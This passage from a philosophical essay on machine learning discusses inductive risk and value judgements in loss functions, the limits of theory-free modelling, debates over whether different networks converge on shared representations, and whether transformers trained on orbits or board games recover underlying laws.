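The argument from inductive risk doesn't depend on canons. In 1953, the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists who accept a hypothesis always risk being wrong, and that the amount of evidence they should demand depends on how bad the mistake would be. Johnson applies this to a program that detects human shapes. An accuracy of 75 percent would be acceptable if the program switched on office lights, but a self-driving car would need near perfection. Sterkenburg doesn't try to answer this argument, and notes that philosophers generally consider it the strongest one against value-free science.

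Rudner was concerned with accepting a finished hypothesis. Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, argues that the same judgement also enters earlier, when engineers train a model. In his example, a bank wants to predict which customers will repay a loan. The engineers can give the training algorithm one penalty for rejecting a customer who would repay and another for accepting one who wouldn't. A bank keen to take risks will set the first penalty higher, while one that values security will set the second higher. The repayment records don't determine the ratio between these penalties, yet different ratios can produce different models from the same records.

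In medicine, the ratio of costs determines when to act. Suppose missing a disease is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and a patient has the disease with probability p. If the hospital sends her home, the expected cost is 9p. If it calls her back for more tests, the expected cost is 1 − p, because the call is a false alarm only when she is healthy. It should call her back when

$$9p>1-p,\quad\text{that is, when } p>0.1$$

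If 100 patients each have a 20 percent chance of having cancer, and a missed cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary scan, sending them all home does as much harm on average as 20 × 9 = 180 unnecessary scans. Calling them all back leads to an average of 80. If both mistakes were equally bad, the threshold for calling a patient back would be 0.5, and the hospital should send them all home. Minimising the error rate is therefore a value judgement too, since it treats a missed cancer as no worse than an unnecessary scan.

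### Is the inference value-laden, or only the problem?

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses and leave decisions to others, rather than accept or reject the hypotheses themselves. For instance, a doctor who wants to give a polio vaccine to a child and a vet who wants to give it to a monkey may need different levels of certainty that it is free of live virus, but they can use the same probability.

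Rudner had anticipated this reply. He thought a scientist who reports a probability of 0.2 accepts the hypothesis that 0.2 is the right number, and could be wrong about that. Jeffrey's defenders answer that a reported probability only expresses a degree of confidence, so reporting it doesn't involve accepting a hypothesis. Johnson grants that computers might come closer than human scientists to the ideal of reporting probabilities without accepting hypotheses. But she thinks programs restricted to this would be of very limited use, and she cites evidence that risk scores influence judges' decisions even when the scores are only meant to inform them.

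There is a mathematical case for Jeffrey's division of labour if the model can give the right probability for every patient. Suppose engineers multiply the log loss on ill patients by nine. The model then learns

$$\frac{9p}{9p+(1-p)}$$

instead of p. This passes 0.5 exactly when p passes 0.1, so the hospital makes the same decisions as it would with an ordinary model and a threshold of 0.1. The engineers can train without knowing the costs, and each hospital can apply its own.

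The division can fail when the model class is restricted. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, and the model may use only one of two symptoms, perhaps because nurses only have time to check one.

| Symptom used | Ill patients missed | False alarms | Total mistakes | Cost at 9 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cough | 40 | 20 | 60 | 380 |
| Fever | 5 | 220 | 225 | 265 |

If both mistakes count equally, training selects cough as the predictor. If a missed illness counts nine times as much as a false alarm, it selects fever. Ordinary training still selects cough when the model predicts probabilities instead, because the average log loss is 0.210 with cough and 0.222 with fever. Patients without a cough then get a probability of illness of about 0.04, below the threshold of 0.1, so the hospital sends 40 ill people home. To avoid this, the engineers needed to know before training how much each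 mistake matters.

Sterkenburg suggests treating the loss as part of the problem statement. On this view, people first decide what counts as a good prediction, and underdetermination arises only once the algorithm generalises from the data. The example fits this view, but the learned rule still depends on the costs. He too finds it hard to clearly separate the problem from the algorithm in real cases. For instance, LeCun's group chose squared error partly because their optimiser needed it.

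Because of inductive risk, a learned decision rule is therefore not free of values. It can still be objective in a conditional sense. If errors are weighted nine to one, using fever gives a lower weighted total of errors for these patients than using the other symptom, and someone who prefers another ratio can check this and agree. Karaca similarly argues that measuring how well a model fits given test data is purely epistemic, since it only requires comparing predictions with recorded labels, but whether the fit is good enough depends on values.

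Karaca also considers the choice of measure epistemic, which is harder to defend. If 1 percent of patients have cancer, a model that calls everyone healthy is 99 percent accurate, and he rightly calls it useless. But it is useless because finding the ill patients matters more to us than sparing healthy ones a scan.

### When the costs fall on different people

A single ratio for weighing one kind of mistake against another may not be enough if mistakes affect some groups more than others. Johnson discusses COMPAS, a program that American judges use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Researchers then proved that a risk score generally can't satisfy several reasonable standards of fairness at once.

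A simplified example shows the conflict. Suppose that in each of two groups of 1,000 defendants, 60 percent of those labelled high risk reoffend and 10 percent of those labelled low risk do, so the labels mean the same in both groups. If 500 people in the first group reoffend and 200 in the second, the program must label 800 people high risk in the first group and 200 in the second. In the first group, 320 of the 500 people who don't reoffend are labelled high risk, or 64 percent. In the second group, 80 of 800 are, or 10 percent. To equalise these rates without better predictions, the developers would have to let the labels mean different things for the two groups.

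Johnson treats standards of fairness as canons of inference, but Sterkenburg prefers to see them as part of the goal that people set for the learner. The example supports him, because the conflict would remain even with unlimited data about both groups, so underdetermination isn't its source. The choice is just as political either way, and people who agree about every number in the example can disagree about which standard the program should meet.

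### Machine learning without theory

A related hope is that machine learning can do without theory. In 2008, an article in the magazine *Wired* announced "the end of theory", on the grounds that large datasets could be understood without it. A 2019 publication by the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute described the standard use of machine learning in science as looking for patterns in a large dataset without considering where the data came from or what scientists already know. Some philosophers also hold that machine learning models, unlike traditional statistical ones, contain no assumptions about the phenomenon being modelled.

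Andrews calls this the theory-free ideal. "Theory" here includes any knowledge of a domain and any concepts people use to describe it. It is sensible not to let a theory determine a study's result in advance, but Andrews argues that researchers cannot remove theory altogether. Generalising always requires background assumptions, and even treating several observations as instances of the same thing requires a concept of that thing. Somebody also has to decide what to measure and on what scale.

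Andrews's main example is AlphaFold 2, the program from Google DeepMind that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Its developers used knowledge of biology at every stage:

- **Data.** They gave the network related sequences from many organisms. If two distant positions in a chain tend to change together over the course of evolution, they may touch when the protein folds. They also supplied known structures of similar proteins.
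- **Architecture.** They treated folding as a problem about which amino acids lie close together in space. The network keeps one representation of the related sequences and another of pairs of amino acids, and uses each to refine the other.
- **Loss.** They added penalties for shapes that violate the known geometry of the bonds between amino acids.
- **Evaluation.** They compared the predictions with structures that laboratories had determined by experiment.

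Andrews contrasts this with a popular way of studying which genes are active in individual cells. Researchers measure thousands of genes per cell, compress the measurements to two dimensions and look for groups in the resulting plot. Supporters praise the method for being free of preconceptions. In 2021, the biologists Tara Chari and Lior Pachter tested it on data whose shape they already knew. The plot obscured the real shape and showed groups that did not exist. The method relied on assumptions about which distances to preserve, and its users hadn't examined them.

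The two cases illustrate the danger well but don't isolate its cause. AlphaFold's developers could train and test their model on known structures. Researchers who explore gene activity usually have no known answer to check against, so the lack of feedback may explain the bad results just as well as the lack of theory does.

### Does the theory have to come from the field?

Termine, Ratti and Facchini argue in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness* (2025) that theory is not inevitable at every stage. They use "theory" more narrowly than Andrews does, to mean the laws, models, background assumptions and vocabulary of the scientific field in which people apply machine learning. Ideas from statistics or learning theory don't count. They claim that building a model can be largely "theory-indifferent" in this sense, although scientists still need the field's theory to use the model in their research.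 They compare such models to phenomenological models, which describe how something behaves without deriving that behaviour from a deeper theory.

Termine and colleagues hold that engineers can choose a standard architecture, let the network find useful features by itself and minimise squared error without knowing anything about the field. AlphaFold shows that knowledge of proteins can help a great deal, but not that every successful model needs such knowledge. Termine and colleagues object that Andrews sometimes says machine learning should use theory and sometimes says it must.

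Much of this disagreement comes from different meanings of "theory". A model can be free of a field's theory but not of assumptions about the field's subject matter, because a learner needs assumptions. The person who makes them doesn't have to get them from the field, or even know what they are. An engineer who trains the same network on mangoes and on proteins relies on assumptions about both, even if she knows nothing about either.

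Engineers who could do without a field's theory then face a practical question about whether to use it, and Termine and colleagues want the debate to move towards that question. If a general method works in many sciences, researchers can transfer it easily and may need less specialised training. Expert knowledge can make a model more accurate, as it probably did for AlphaFold, but using it can also build the experts' mistakes into the model.

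A result can rely on theory and still be objective in the sense of independent agreement. AlphaFold's developers used theory throughout, and its predictions came close to the protein shapes that laboratories found by experiment. The agreement isn't entirely independent, because experimenters also use chemists' knowledge of bonds to work out a structure. It is still good evidence, because their measurements could have contradicted the predictions.

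## Whether different models arrive at the same structure

Researchers have recently looked inside neural networks for the kind of agreement that supported AlphaFold's predictions. If a network trained only on pictures and another trained only on text organised things in the same way, that organisation might reflect the world and not just the networks. This would be objectivity in the sense of independent agreement, if the networks really are independent.

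### Comparing networks from the inside

Each layer of a network turns an input, such as a picture, into a list of numbers called a representation. Two networks' lists can have different lengths, and the fifth number in one has no particular connection with the fifth in the other. Researchers therefore give both networks the same items and compare how the items' representations relate to each other within each network. To compare a vision model with a language model, they give pictures to the first and matching captions to the second.

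One measure is nearest-neighbour overlap. For each item i, let N(i) be the k items that a network represents most similarly. The overlap between networks A and B is the average share of these neighbours that they have in common:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

If the vision model puts a peach and a lemon closest to a mango, and the language model puts a peach and a banana closest, the overlap for the mango is 1/2.

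Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses the similarities between all pairs of items. For each network, we subtract the average representation and fill a table K with the inner product of every two items, which is large when their lists point in the same direction. CKA compares the two tables:

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K^A_{ij}K^B_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}(K^A_{ij})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}(K^B_{ij})^2}}$$

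It is 1 when the tables are the same apart from scale. The two measures can disagree sharply, as when two networks represent each of six pictures by a single number:

| | Mango | Peach | Car | Bus | Cat | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Network B | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 10 | 11 |

Every picture has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so the overlap for k = 1 is 1. But CKA is only 0.25, because A puts the vehicles between the fruit and the animals, while B puts the animals in the middle.

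### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argued that the representations in different networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), the work began in early 2023, when it was clear that larger networks trained on more data did better, but not clear why.

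Huh and colleagues surveyed earlier examples and also compared vision models with language models on 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions, using each item's ten nearest neighbours (k = 10). Better language models shared more neighbours with the vision models, though the trend was weak when similarity was measured with CKA instead. The overlap was low. For one pair of models, *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports an overlap of 0.135, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten, although chance would give only about 0.01.

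"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three causes of convergence. Fewer representations suit a network that has to do many tasks, since each task rules some out. A larger network is more likely to come close to the best representation, if there is one. And networks tend to learn simple functions, which may lead them to the same solution among the many that fit the data.

An idealised argument also shows how networks trained on pictures and networks trained on text could learn the same structure. Suppose mangoes and knives each appear in 10 percent of scenes, and appear together in 2 percent. If they were unrelated, they would appear together in 1 percent. The logarithm of the ratio of 2 percent to 1 percent, ln 2 or about 0.69, measures how strongly they are associated. If every scene has its own picture and its own description, we get 0.69 whether we count pictures or descriptions,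 so two networks that learned only such statistics would learn the same ones.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) points out that this assumes a one-to-one match between events and observations. Descriptions usually leave things out. If half of the descriptions of scenes with both objects omitted the knife, the 0.69 would fall to about 0.11 when computed from the text. The paper also objects that such statistics are not a representation, so representations can't converge to them. This objection seems less serious, because networks could still converge to representations whose similarities match the statistics.

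### Correcting for chance

In February 2026, Gröger, Wen and Brbić showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks can look more alike for reasons unrelated to what they learned.

One reason is width, which is how many numbers each representation contains. If two networks output pure noise for 1,024 items, their CKA averages about 0.11 when each representation has 128 numbers, 0.5 when it has 1,024, and 0.8 when it has 4,096. Long lists of random numbers are nearly at right angles to each other, so each network's similarity table has large values only where an item is compared with itself, and the two tables look alike. Nearest-neighbour overlap doesn't have this problem, because its chance level is k/(n − 1) at any width.

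The other reason is that deeper networks have more layers to compare. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 pairs, and two with 32 layers each give 1,024. The more pairs there are, the higher the best score tends to be by chance, just as the best of 1,000 coin-flipping classifiers looked good on twenty mangoes.

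Gröger and colleagues correct for both with a permutation test:

1. Shuffle the captions, so that they no longer belong to their pictures.
2. Recompute the score for every pair of layers, using the same shuffle throughout, and keep the highest.
3. Repeat this, for instance 200 times, and find the threshold τ that only about 5 percent of the scores exceed.
4. Replace the real score s with (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or with zero if s is below τ.

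A score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20. A perfect score stays at 1.

They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language models' ranking by performance fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. For Procrustes distance, another global measure, it fell from 0.89 to 0.39, but for nearest-neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. The networks increasingly matched in which items are neighbours, but not in how far apart the items are.

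Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker claim, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which says that networks converge to shared local neighbourhoods. Networks A and B in the table of six pictures would satisfy this claim, although their overall arrangements differ. Networks with the same overall arrangement also have the same neighbourhoods, so the Platonic hypothesis implies the Aristotelian one.

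### How close the neighbours are

Even agreement on nearest neighbours depends on which items are in the collection. Among 1,024 pictures, the closest match to a car may be any other vehicle, because the collection contains nothing more similar. Among millions, a vision model can match the car to another in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption to one about the same make of car.

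Koepke and colleagues tested this by enlarging the collection. With k = 10, the overlap fell from 0.135 on 1,024 pairs to 0.008 on 15 million. That is still far above chance, but identical representations would score 1 on a collection of any size. The overlap between models of the same kind stayed stable. The gain from better language models levelled off among recent ones. They conclude that pictures and text lead to the same broad categories but different arrangements within them. They compare this to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea that each species lives in its own perceptual world.

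In October, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the fall comes at least partly from a change of scale. The ten nearest neighbours in a larger collection are closer to the item, so comparing the same number of neighbours, k, tests finer distinctions. If k grows in proportion to the collection, the overlap stays roughly constant. The fall still matters, because it shows that vision and language models mostly do not agree on fine distinctions, whereas copies of one language model trained from different random seeds do. When Shi and colleagues enlarged a collection from 256 to 16,384 pictures, the typical overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, but the overlap between the copies barely changed.

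### Relations and distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) objects that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once. Nearest-neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two differences, the paper adds a global measure that ignores exact distances. It finds each network's minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all items with the smallest total length, and counts how many links two networks' trees share.

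After the permutation test, all 204 pairs of models still shared more links than chance would explain, and the overlap generally grew with model size. You et al. then reduced the credit for each shared link or neighbour according to how much its length differed between the networks. At a moderate setting, where a 10 percent difference in length receives about 39 percent of the credit, the local score fell to 39 percent of its original value and the global score to 35 percent. Any stricter test lowers the score, but the growth with model size also weakened, both locally and globally. They conclude that networks converge on relations between items much more than on distances, and that this holds beyond local neighbourhoods.

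The trees are weaker evidence for that last point than they appear, because a minimum spanning tree always links every item to its nearest neighbour. In the six-picture example, the two trees share three of their five links, all between nearest neighbours (mango and peach, car and bus, cat and dog). The other two links, which connect the groups and determine the global arrangement, differ between the trees. Shi and colleagues found that about 88 percent of the links shared by real vision and language models joined nearest neighbours. The models shared more of the remaining links than expected by chance, but there was no established trend with model size.

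### Whether the correction removes a real trend

Shi and colleagues also question the correction. The chance level of CKA differs between layers, and the permutation test takes the highest score over all layers in each shuffle. The layers with the highest chance level therefore set the threshold, even if the real match is in other layers.

Suppose a small model has a best score of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.50, and a large one has a best score of 0.70 and a threshold of 0.65. The corrected scores are 0.20 and 0.14, so agreement seems to decline with size. But if the best match in both models occurs in layers with a chance level of only 0.30, correcting with that level gives 0.43 for the small model and 0.57 for the large one, so agreement rises with size.

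To see whether this happens in practice, they measured the trend as the rank correlation between CKA and model size in four families of language models:

| Language models | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In the families where the trend vanished or reversed, the chance level grew at least as fast as the score, while in Pythia it grew more slowly. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers, either in the middle or at the end, the corrected trend kept its sign in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

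That seems right, since their results don't establish convergence either. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, so even a perfect trend could easily arise by chance. The trends also depend on how researchers prepare the representations. Huh and colleagues limited extreme values and then scaled every list to the same length. With this preparation, the BLOOMZ trends at the middle layer were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap. With scaling alone, they were −1.00 and −0.92. A trend that reverses after such a technical change is poor evidence about the structure of reality, whether it is measured by CKA or by neighbour overlap.

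### Agreement where models fail

*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared the representations of 14 language models on 800 problems and found them more alike on problems that few models solved than on problems that most solved. Their similarity, measured by centered kernel alignment (CKA), averaged 0.897 on problems that at most four models solved and 0.830 on problems that at least ten solved. We might expect the opposite if networks converge because they represent reality accurately.

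Mathematics was an exception, with agreement of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed must work similarly, but they admit that they thought of this after seeing the result. Agreement also fell from 0.875 in the layers before a model's success or failure became detectable to 0.274 in the later ones.

Untrained networks, whose weights were still random, had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for the trained ones. Much of the similarity therefore comes from the shared architecture and input, and training made the networks less alike.

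Usama and Chang did not apply the permutation correction, and CKA is easily inflated when there are a few hundred problems and thousands of numbers per representation. However, nearest-neighbour overlap showed the same pattern. It was higher on hard problems (0.645) than on easy ones (0.584), and higher for untrained networks (0.592) than for trained ones (0.435). The results show that a high similarity score can have little to do with learning. They apply less to vision and language models, which receive different inputs and so can't produce similar representations merely by passing the same text through similar layers.

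### Independent witnesses

Agreement between sources supports a conclusion only to the extent that the sources could have disagreed. Suppose a friend has a 90 percent chance of reporting that two mango varieties differ if they do, and a 20 percent chance if they don't. If the probability of a difference starts at 50 percent, her report raises it to 82 percent. A second, independent report from an equally reliable friend raises it to 95 percent. If the second friend only repeats the first report, the probability stays at 82 percent.

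The networks in these comparisons have much in common. The language models learned from overlapping collections of text, and nearly all the networks are transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. Some of the vision models learned from pictures matched with captions, so they had already learned from language. Others learned to sort pictures into categories that people had chosen. Vision models trained on pictures alone provide better evidence, but even they learned from photographs that people thought worth taking. A hundred models trained on mangoes from the shopper's first market might all group the fruit by colour, but their agreement would not show that the colour rule holds elsewhere.

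Whether models arrive at the same structure also depends on whether they share a training objective. Shi and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, two learners with different training objectives end up with all distances in the same order, but not with the same distances. When they trained real networks on small pictures, even this weaker match failed. All 64 pairs of networks with different objectives fell short of the standard for matching neighbours that the researchers had set in advance.

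*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports evidence that world models, which predict how an environment changes, converge within limits set by their architecture. But if the models learn the same environment, their agreement can reveal at most the structure of that environment.

### The best case for convergence

Networks trained on different data might still all learn some of the same facts about objects. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) propose that the structure networks share is information about which attributes each object has. In their model, a representation is a weighted sum of directions, one for each attribute, plus noise. The attributes are the same for all networks, but the weights, directions and noise vary between networks.

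This could explain why different networks give items the same neighbours but different distances. Suppose a mango is a sweet yellow fruit, a lemon is a sour yellow fruit, and a school bus is a large yellow vehicle. The mango shares two attributes with the lemon and one with the bus. If a network represents each attribute as a direction at right angles to the others and gives every attribute a weight of 1, the mango's inner product is 2 with the lemon and 1 with the bus. If another network gives yellow a weight of 0.5 instead, the inner products are 1.25 and 0.25. Both networks place the mango closer to the lemon, but the ratio of the inner products is 2 to 1 in the first network and 5 to 1 in the second.

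Bangachev and colleagues extracted such attributes from a range of networks and found that the attributes often matched better across pictures and text than the full representations did. They also found that language models and text-embedding models agree more about common words than about rare ones. The disagreement shrank roughly with the square root of a word's frequency, as it would if the networks were estimating the same quantities from samples.

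This is good evidence that the networks have a common target, but the target could be the way people use words. Pictures are a better check, since a photograph of a mango shows its colour whether or not anyone mentions it. But the attributes that appear in both pictures and captions are mostly the ones people notice and write about. A broad division into fruit, vehicles and animals might well exist in the world, but this evidence doesn't rule out that networks share it because people do.

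### What a representation is about

Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that even perfect alignment between networks would not settle what they represent. They use Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem. Suppose a pattern of activity occurs when a network receives a picture of a dog, but also when it receives a badly lit picture of a horse. The pattern could represent dogs, with an occasional mistake, or it could correctly represent things that are either dogs or badly lit horses. How often the pattern occurs with each kind of picture doesn't determine which interpretation is correct. A second network that responds to the same pictures in the same way would align perfectly with the first, but that wouldn't determine what either network represents.

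Many philosophers answer that content depends on function. On this view, the pattern represents dogs if its job is to help the system deal with dogs, and it fails at that job when it responds to a horse. The classical versions derive such functions from evolution, which would leave language models without any. Landau and Keren prefer Nicholas Shea's account, on which functions can also come from learning and successful use. A trained network could then have representations in the full sense, but to show that it does, researchers would have to find out how later parts of the network use them.

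The objection has little force against the modest claim that networks develop similar statistical structure. It matters for the stronger claim that they are converging on reality. Huh and colleagues connect this stronger claim with convergent realism, the view that successful scientific theories progressively reveal the structure of the world. To evaluate it, we need to know what the shared structure is about and when it would count as wrong.

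Usama and Chang ran roughly the kind of test that Landau and Keren ask for. They trained a simple classifier on one language model's representations to predict whether that model would answer correctly, then applied it to other models. It was right 66 percent of the time, slightly better than the 62.9 percent from always guessing the more common outcome. They then removed the relevant information from the representations to see whether the models relied on it. On problems that at least ten of the 14 models had solved, removing it changed only 5.5 percent of the answers on average.

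## Whether accurate prediction recovers the law behind the data

Networks may come to agree on which things are alike without learning what makes those things behave as they do. The history of astronomy illustrates the difference. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which let him predict its position very accurately. Isaac Newton later found that any two bodies attract each other with a force proportional to the product of their masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. This law explains the elliptical orbits, and also tides and falling apples, which Kepler's ellipses don't cover.

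A network that predicts the positions of planets can reach a low loss by fitting the patterns in their orbits, as Kepler did. A low loss alone therefore doesn't show whether the network has also learned anything like Newton's law of gravitation.

### Two laws for one orbit

*When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (2026) describes an orbit from which nobody could work out the law behind it. Suppose a planet circles the sun at a distance of 1 and a speed of 1. Inverse-square attraction produces this motion if it gives an acceleration of 1 at that distance. So does a pull that grows in proportion to distance, like that of a spring, if it gives the same acceleration there. The planet always stays at the distance where the two pulls are equal, so both laws put it in the same place at every moment. A model could predict this orbit perfectly for any length of time, and its predictions would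 fit both laws equally well.

The two laws give different orbits when the planet's starting conditions change. A planet that starts at distance 1 with a sideways speed of 1.2 moves out to a distance of 2.57 under inverse-square attraction, but only to 1.2 under the spring-like pull. Recovering the law therefore requires data from varied orbits.

### A transformer trained on simulated planets

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether varied orbits are enough. They simulated ten million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, with varied masses, distances and orbit shapes. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, which served as tokens, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position from the earlier ones. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in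 position. One step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from predicting no movement.

They then fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force on each planet. For our own solar system, they supplied the true force at 1 percent of the recorded moments, and the predictions for the rest were poor. In a larger test, they fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in 9,000 simulated systems and drew five samples of its predictions for other systems. For each sample, a program searched for a short formula that gave the force in terms of the two masses, m₁ and m₂, and the distance r. It found a different formula each time, including

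$$F\propto\cos\big(\cos(2.19\,m_1)\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad F\propto\sin\Big(r+8569.2+\frac{1}{m_1}\Big)$$

None of the five resembled Newton's law, and three did not contain the distance. As a check, the researchers made predictions with a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities. The same search recovered Newton's law from those predictions all five times.

Vafa and colleagues say that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample. This slightly overstates the result, because one fine-tuned network made all the predictions. The changing formulas show that no short formula, including Newton's law, describes those predictions well.

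Some of the failure may be unavoidable. A light planet's mass hardly affects its orbit, so estimating it would barely help a model predict positions, but the force on the planet is proportional to that mass. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by revealing two force values from each test system, which in principle is enough to work out the product of the masses and leaves only the effect of distance to predict. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion. The search then gave m₁e⁻ʳ, which falls with distance, as the force should, but is still wrong.

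Three leading language models of 2025 also did poorly when given a planet's positions and ten force values without being told what the values represented. Their training data almost certainly contained Newton's law many times. Much stronger models have appeared since, so I wouldn't conclude much from this result.

### Treating equal states alike and telling different states apart

The force experiment tests one law. For a more general test, Vafa and colleagues introduced the inductive bias probe, which examines how a model extrapolates from a few examples. For a world with finitely many states, it works like this:

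1. Assign 0 or 1 to each state at random.
2. Fine-tune the model on a small set of inputs with these labels.
3. Record its predictions for other inputs.
4. Start again from the original model with new random labels, 100 times in all.

The two measures are how often the model gives the same prediction for two inputs that lead to the same state, and how often it gives different predictions for two inputs that lead to different states.

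Suppose a counter starts at position 1 on a track with five positions. R moves it one position right, and L moves it one position left. The sequences R and RLR both end at position 2, and RR and RRLR both end at position 3. The fine-tuning set contains labels for only R and RR. There are four equally likely ways to label the two positions, and in two of them both positions get the same label.

| What the learner goes by | Agreement, same position | Disagreement, different positions |
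|---|---|---|
| Position | 1 | 0.5 |
| Number of moves | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Legal next moves | 1 | 0 |
| Coin flips | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The learner that uses position scores perfectly, because the labels of the two positions differ only half the time. The learner that counts moves gives RLR and RRLR the label of RR, the labelled sequence closest to them in length, so it gets RLR wrong whenever the labels differ. Moves in both directions are legal from positions 2 and 3, so a learner that uses legal next moves treats all four sequences alike. A learner that flips coins matches the perfect learner on disagreement, so the probe needs both measures. Vafa and colleagues rescale them so that 1 is a perfect score and 0 is no better than an uninformative model.

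They applied the probe to such a track and to Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip any opposing discs they trap. The networks learned to predict the next move from a list of earlier moves. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that an earlier model of this kind never receives the rules or the board as input. After training, the networks' top predictions were legal moves 100 percent of the time on the track and at least 99.2 percent in Othello.

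The table gives the rescaled scores for the transformer and the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one token at a time and carries a summary forward. "Untrained" networks started the probe with random weights.

| | Track, same state | Track, different states | Othello, same state | Othello, different states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.268 | 0.742 | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Transformer, trained | 0.483 | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.624 |
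| LSTM, untrained | 0.456 | 0.718 | 0.438 | 0.681 |
| LSTM, trained | 0.782 | 0.921 | 0.563 | 0.610 |

After learning to play Othello almost perfectly, the transformer was no better at treating identical boards alike and was worse at telling different boards apart. On the track, scores were high with few positions and fell as the number of positions grew to five.

However, the transformer had learned something useful about the board. When fine-tuned to predict which colour had more discs, it was right 95.6 percent of the time, compared with 75.4 percent for a transformer that started from random weights.

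The trained transformer seems to have learned something closer to the set of legal moves. It scored 0.625 at telling different boards apart when their legal moves differed, but only 0.458 when their legal moves were the same. All five kinds of network showed a gap in this direction, both in Othello and on the track. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to output the board itself, the networks often produced wrong boards that still had the right legal moves.

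### Recovering the force

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the orbit experiment failed because of its set-up. The 7,000 bins were unrelated tokens, so the transformer had to learn from data that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. It learned this imperfectly, and an inverse-square force is hard to compute without accurate distances. Liu and colleagues gave the network ordinary coordinates instead, and added noise to the past positions during training to make it more robust to its own small errors.

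This improved the predictions but did not produce Newton's law. The researchers used linear probes, which estimate a quantity as a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers. When the network received the last 100 positions, the probes recovered the length and width of the ellipse with an R² (the share of variation explained) of about 0.998, but the force with an R² of only about 0.9. When the network received just the last two positions, the R² was 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the length and width.

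A formula for the next position helps explain why. For a short time step Δt,

$$\mathbf r_{\text{next}}\approx 2\,\mathbf r_{\text{now}}-\mathbf r_{\text{previous}}+\mathbf a\,\Delta t^2$$

Without the acceleration **a**, the planet would continue in a straight line. In the circular orbit from earlier, with a time step of 0.2, a planet that was at (0.98, −0.20) and is now at (1, 0) would move to (1.02, 0.20) in a straight line, but it reaches (0.98, 0.20). The difference of −0.04 in the x-coordinate is the acceleration, −1, times 0.2². A network given only two positions has to compute this acceleration from the planet's distance and direction from the sun, which amounts to using Newton's law, whereas a network given a hundred positions can fit a curve to them and extend it.

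The network with the longer record predicted more accurately, so a developer choosing between the two by test error would pick the one that fits ellipses. Nothing in the data counts against that choice, because neither experiment included the pull of planets on each other and all the orbits were therefore ellipses. Vafa and colleagues' simulation placed the planets by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position along its ellipse at any time. A law of force would have helped more if the planets had disturbed each other's orbits.

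Liu and colleagues show that an ordinary transformer can learn to compute forces from positions alone. But they limited its input to two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law. All their planets also orbited the same sun. If the suns had different masses, as in the earlier experiment, two positions would not reveal how strongly the sun pulls, so the network could not predict accurately. They searched the network for the force and found it, but did not test whether the network would use it in a new task, which the inductive bias probe measures.

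### Hiding the steps in between

Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, changed the training data. They built artificial worlds with 1,024 states and rules such as "right undoes left", then withheld 5 percent of the transitions, choosing ones that can be inferred from the rest. For example, if left leads from state 2 to state 1, right must lead from 1 to 2.

Models trained to predict each next state fitted the training data but did no better than chance on the withheld transitions. Other models, trained on the same paths, had to predict each state from the starting point and the list of actions, without being given the states in between. Their accuracy on the withheld transitions averaged 96 percent for three kinds of rule.

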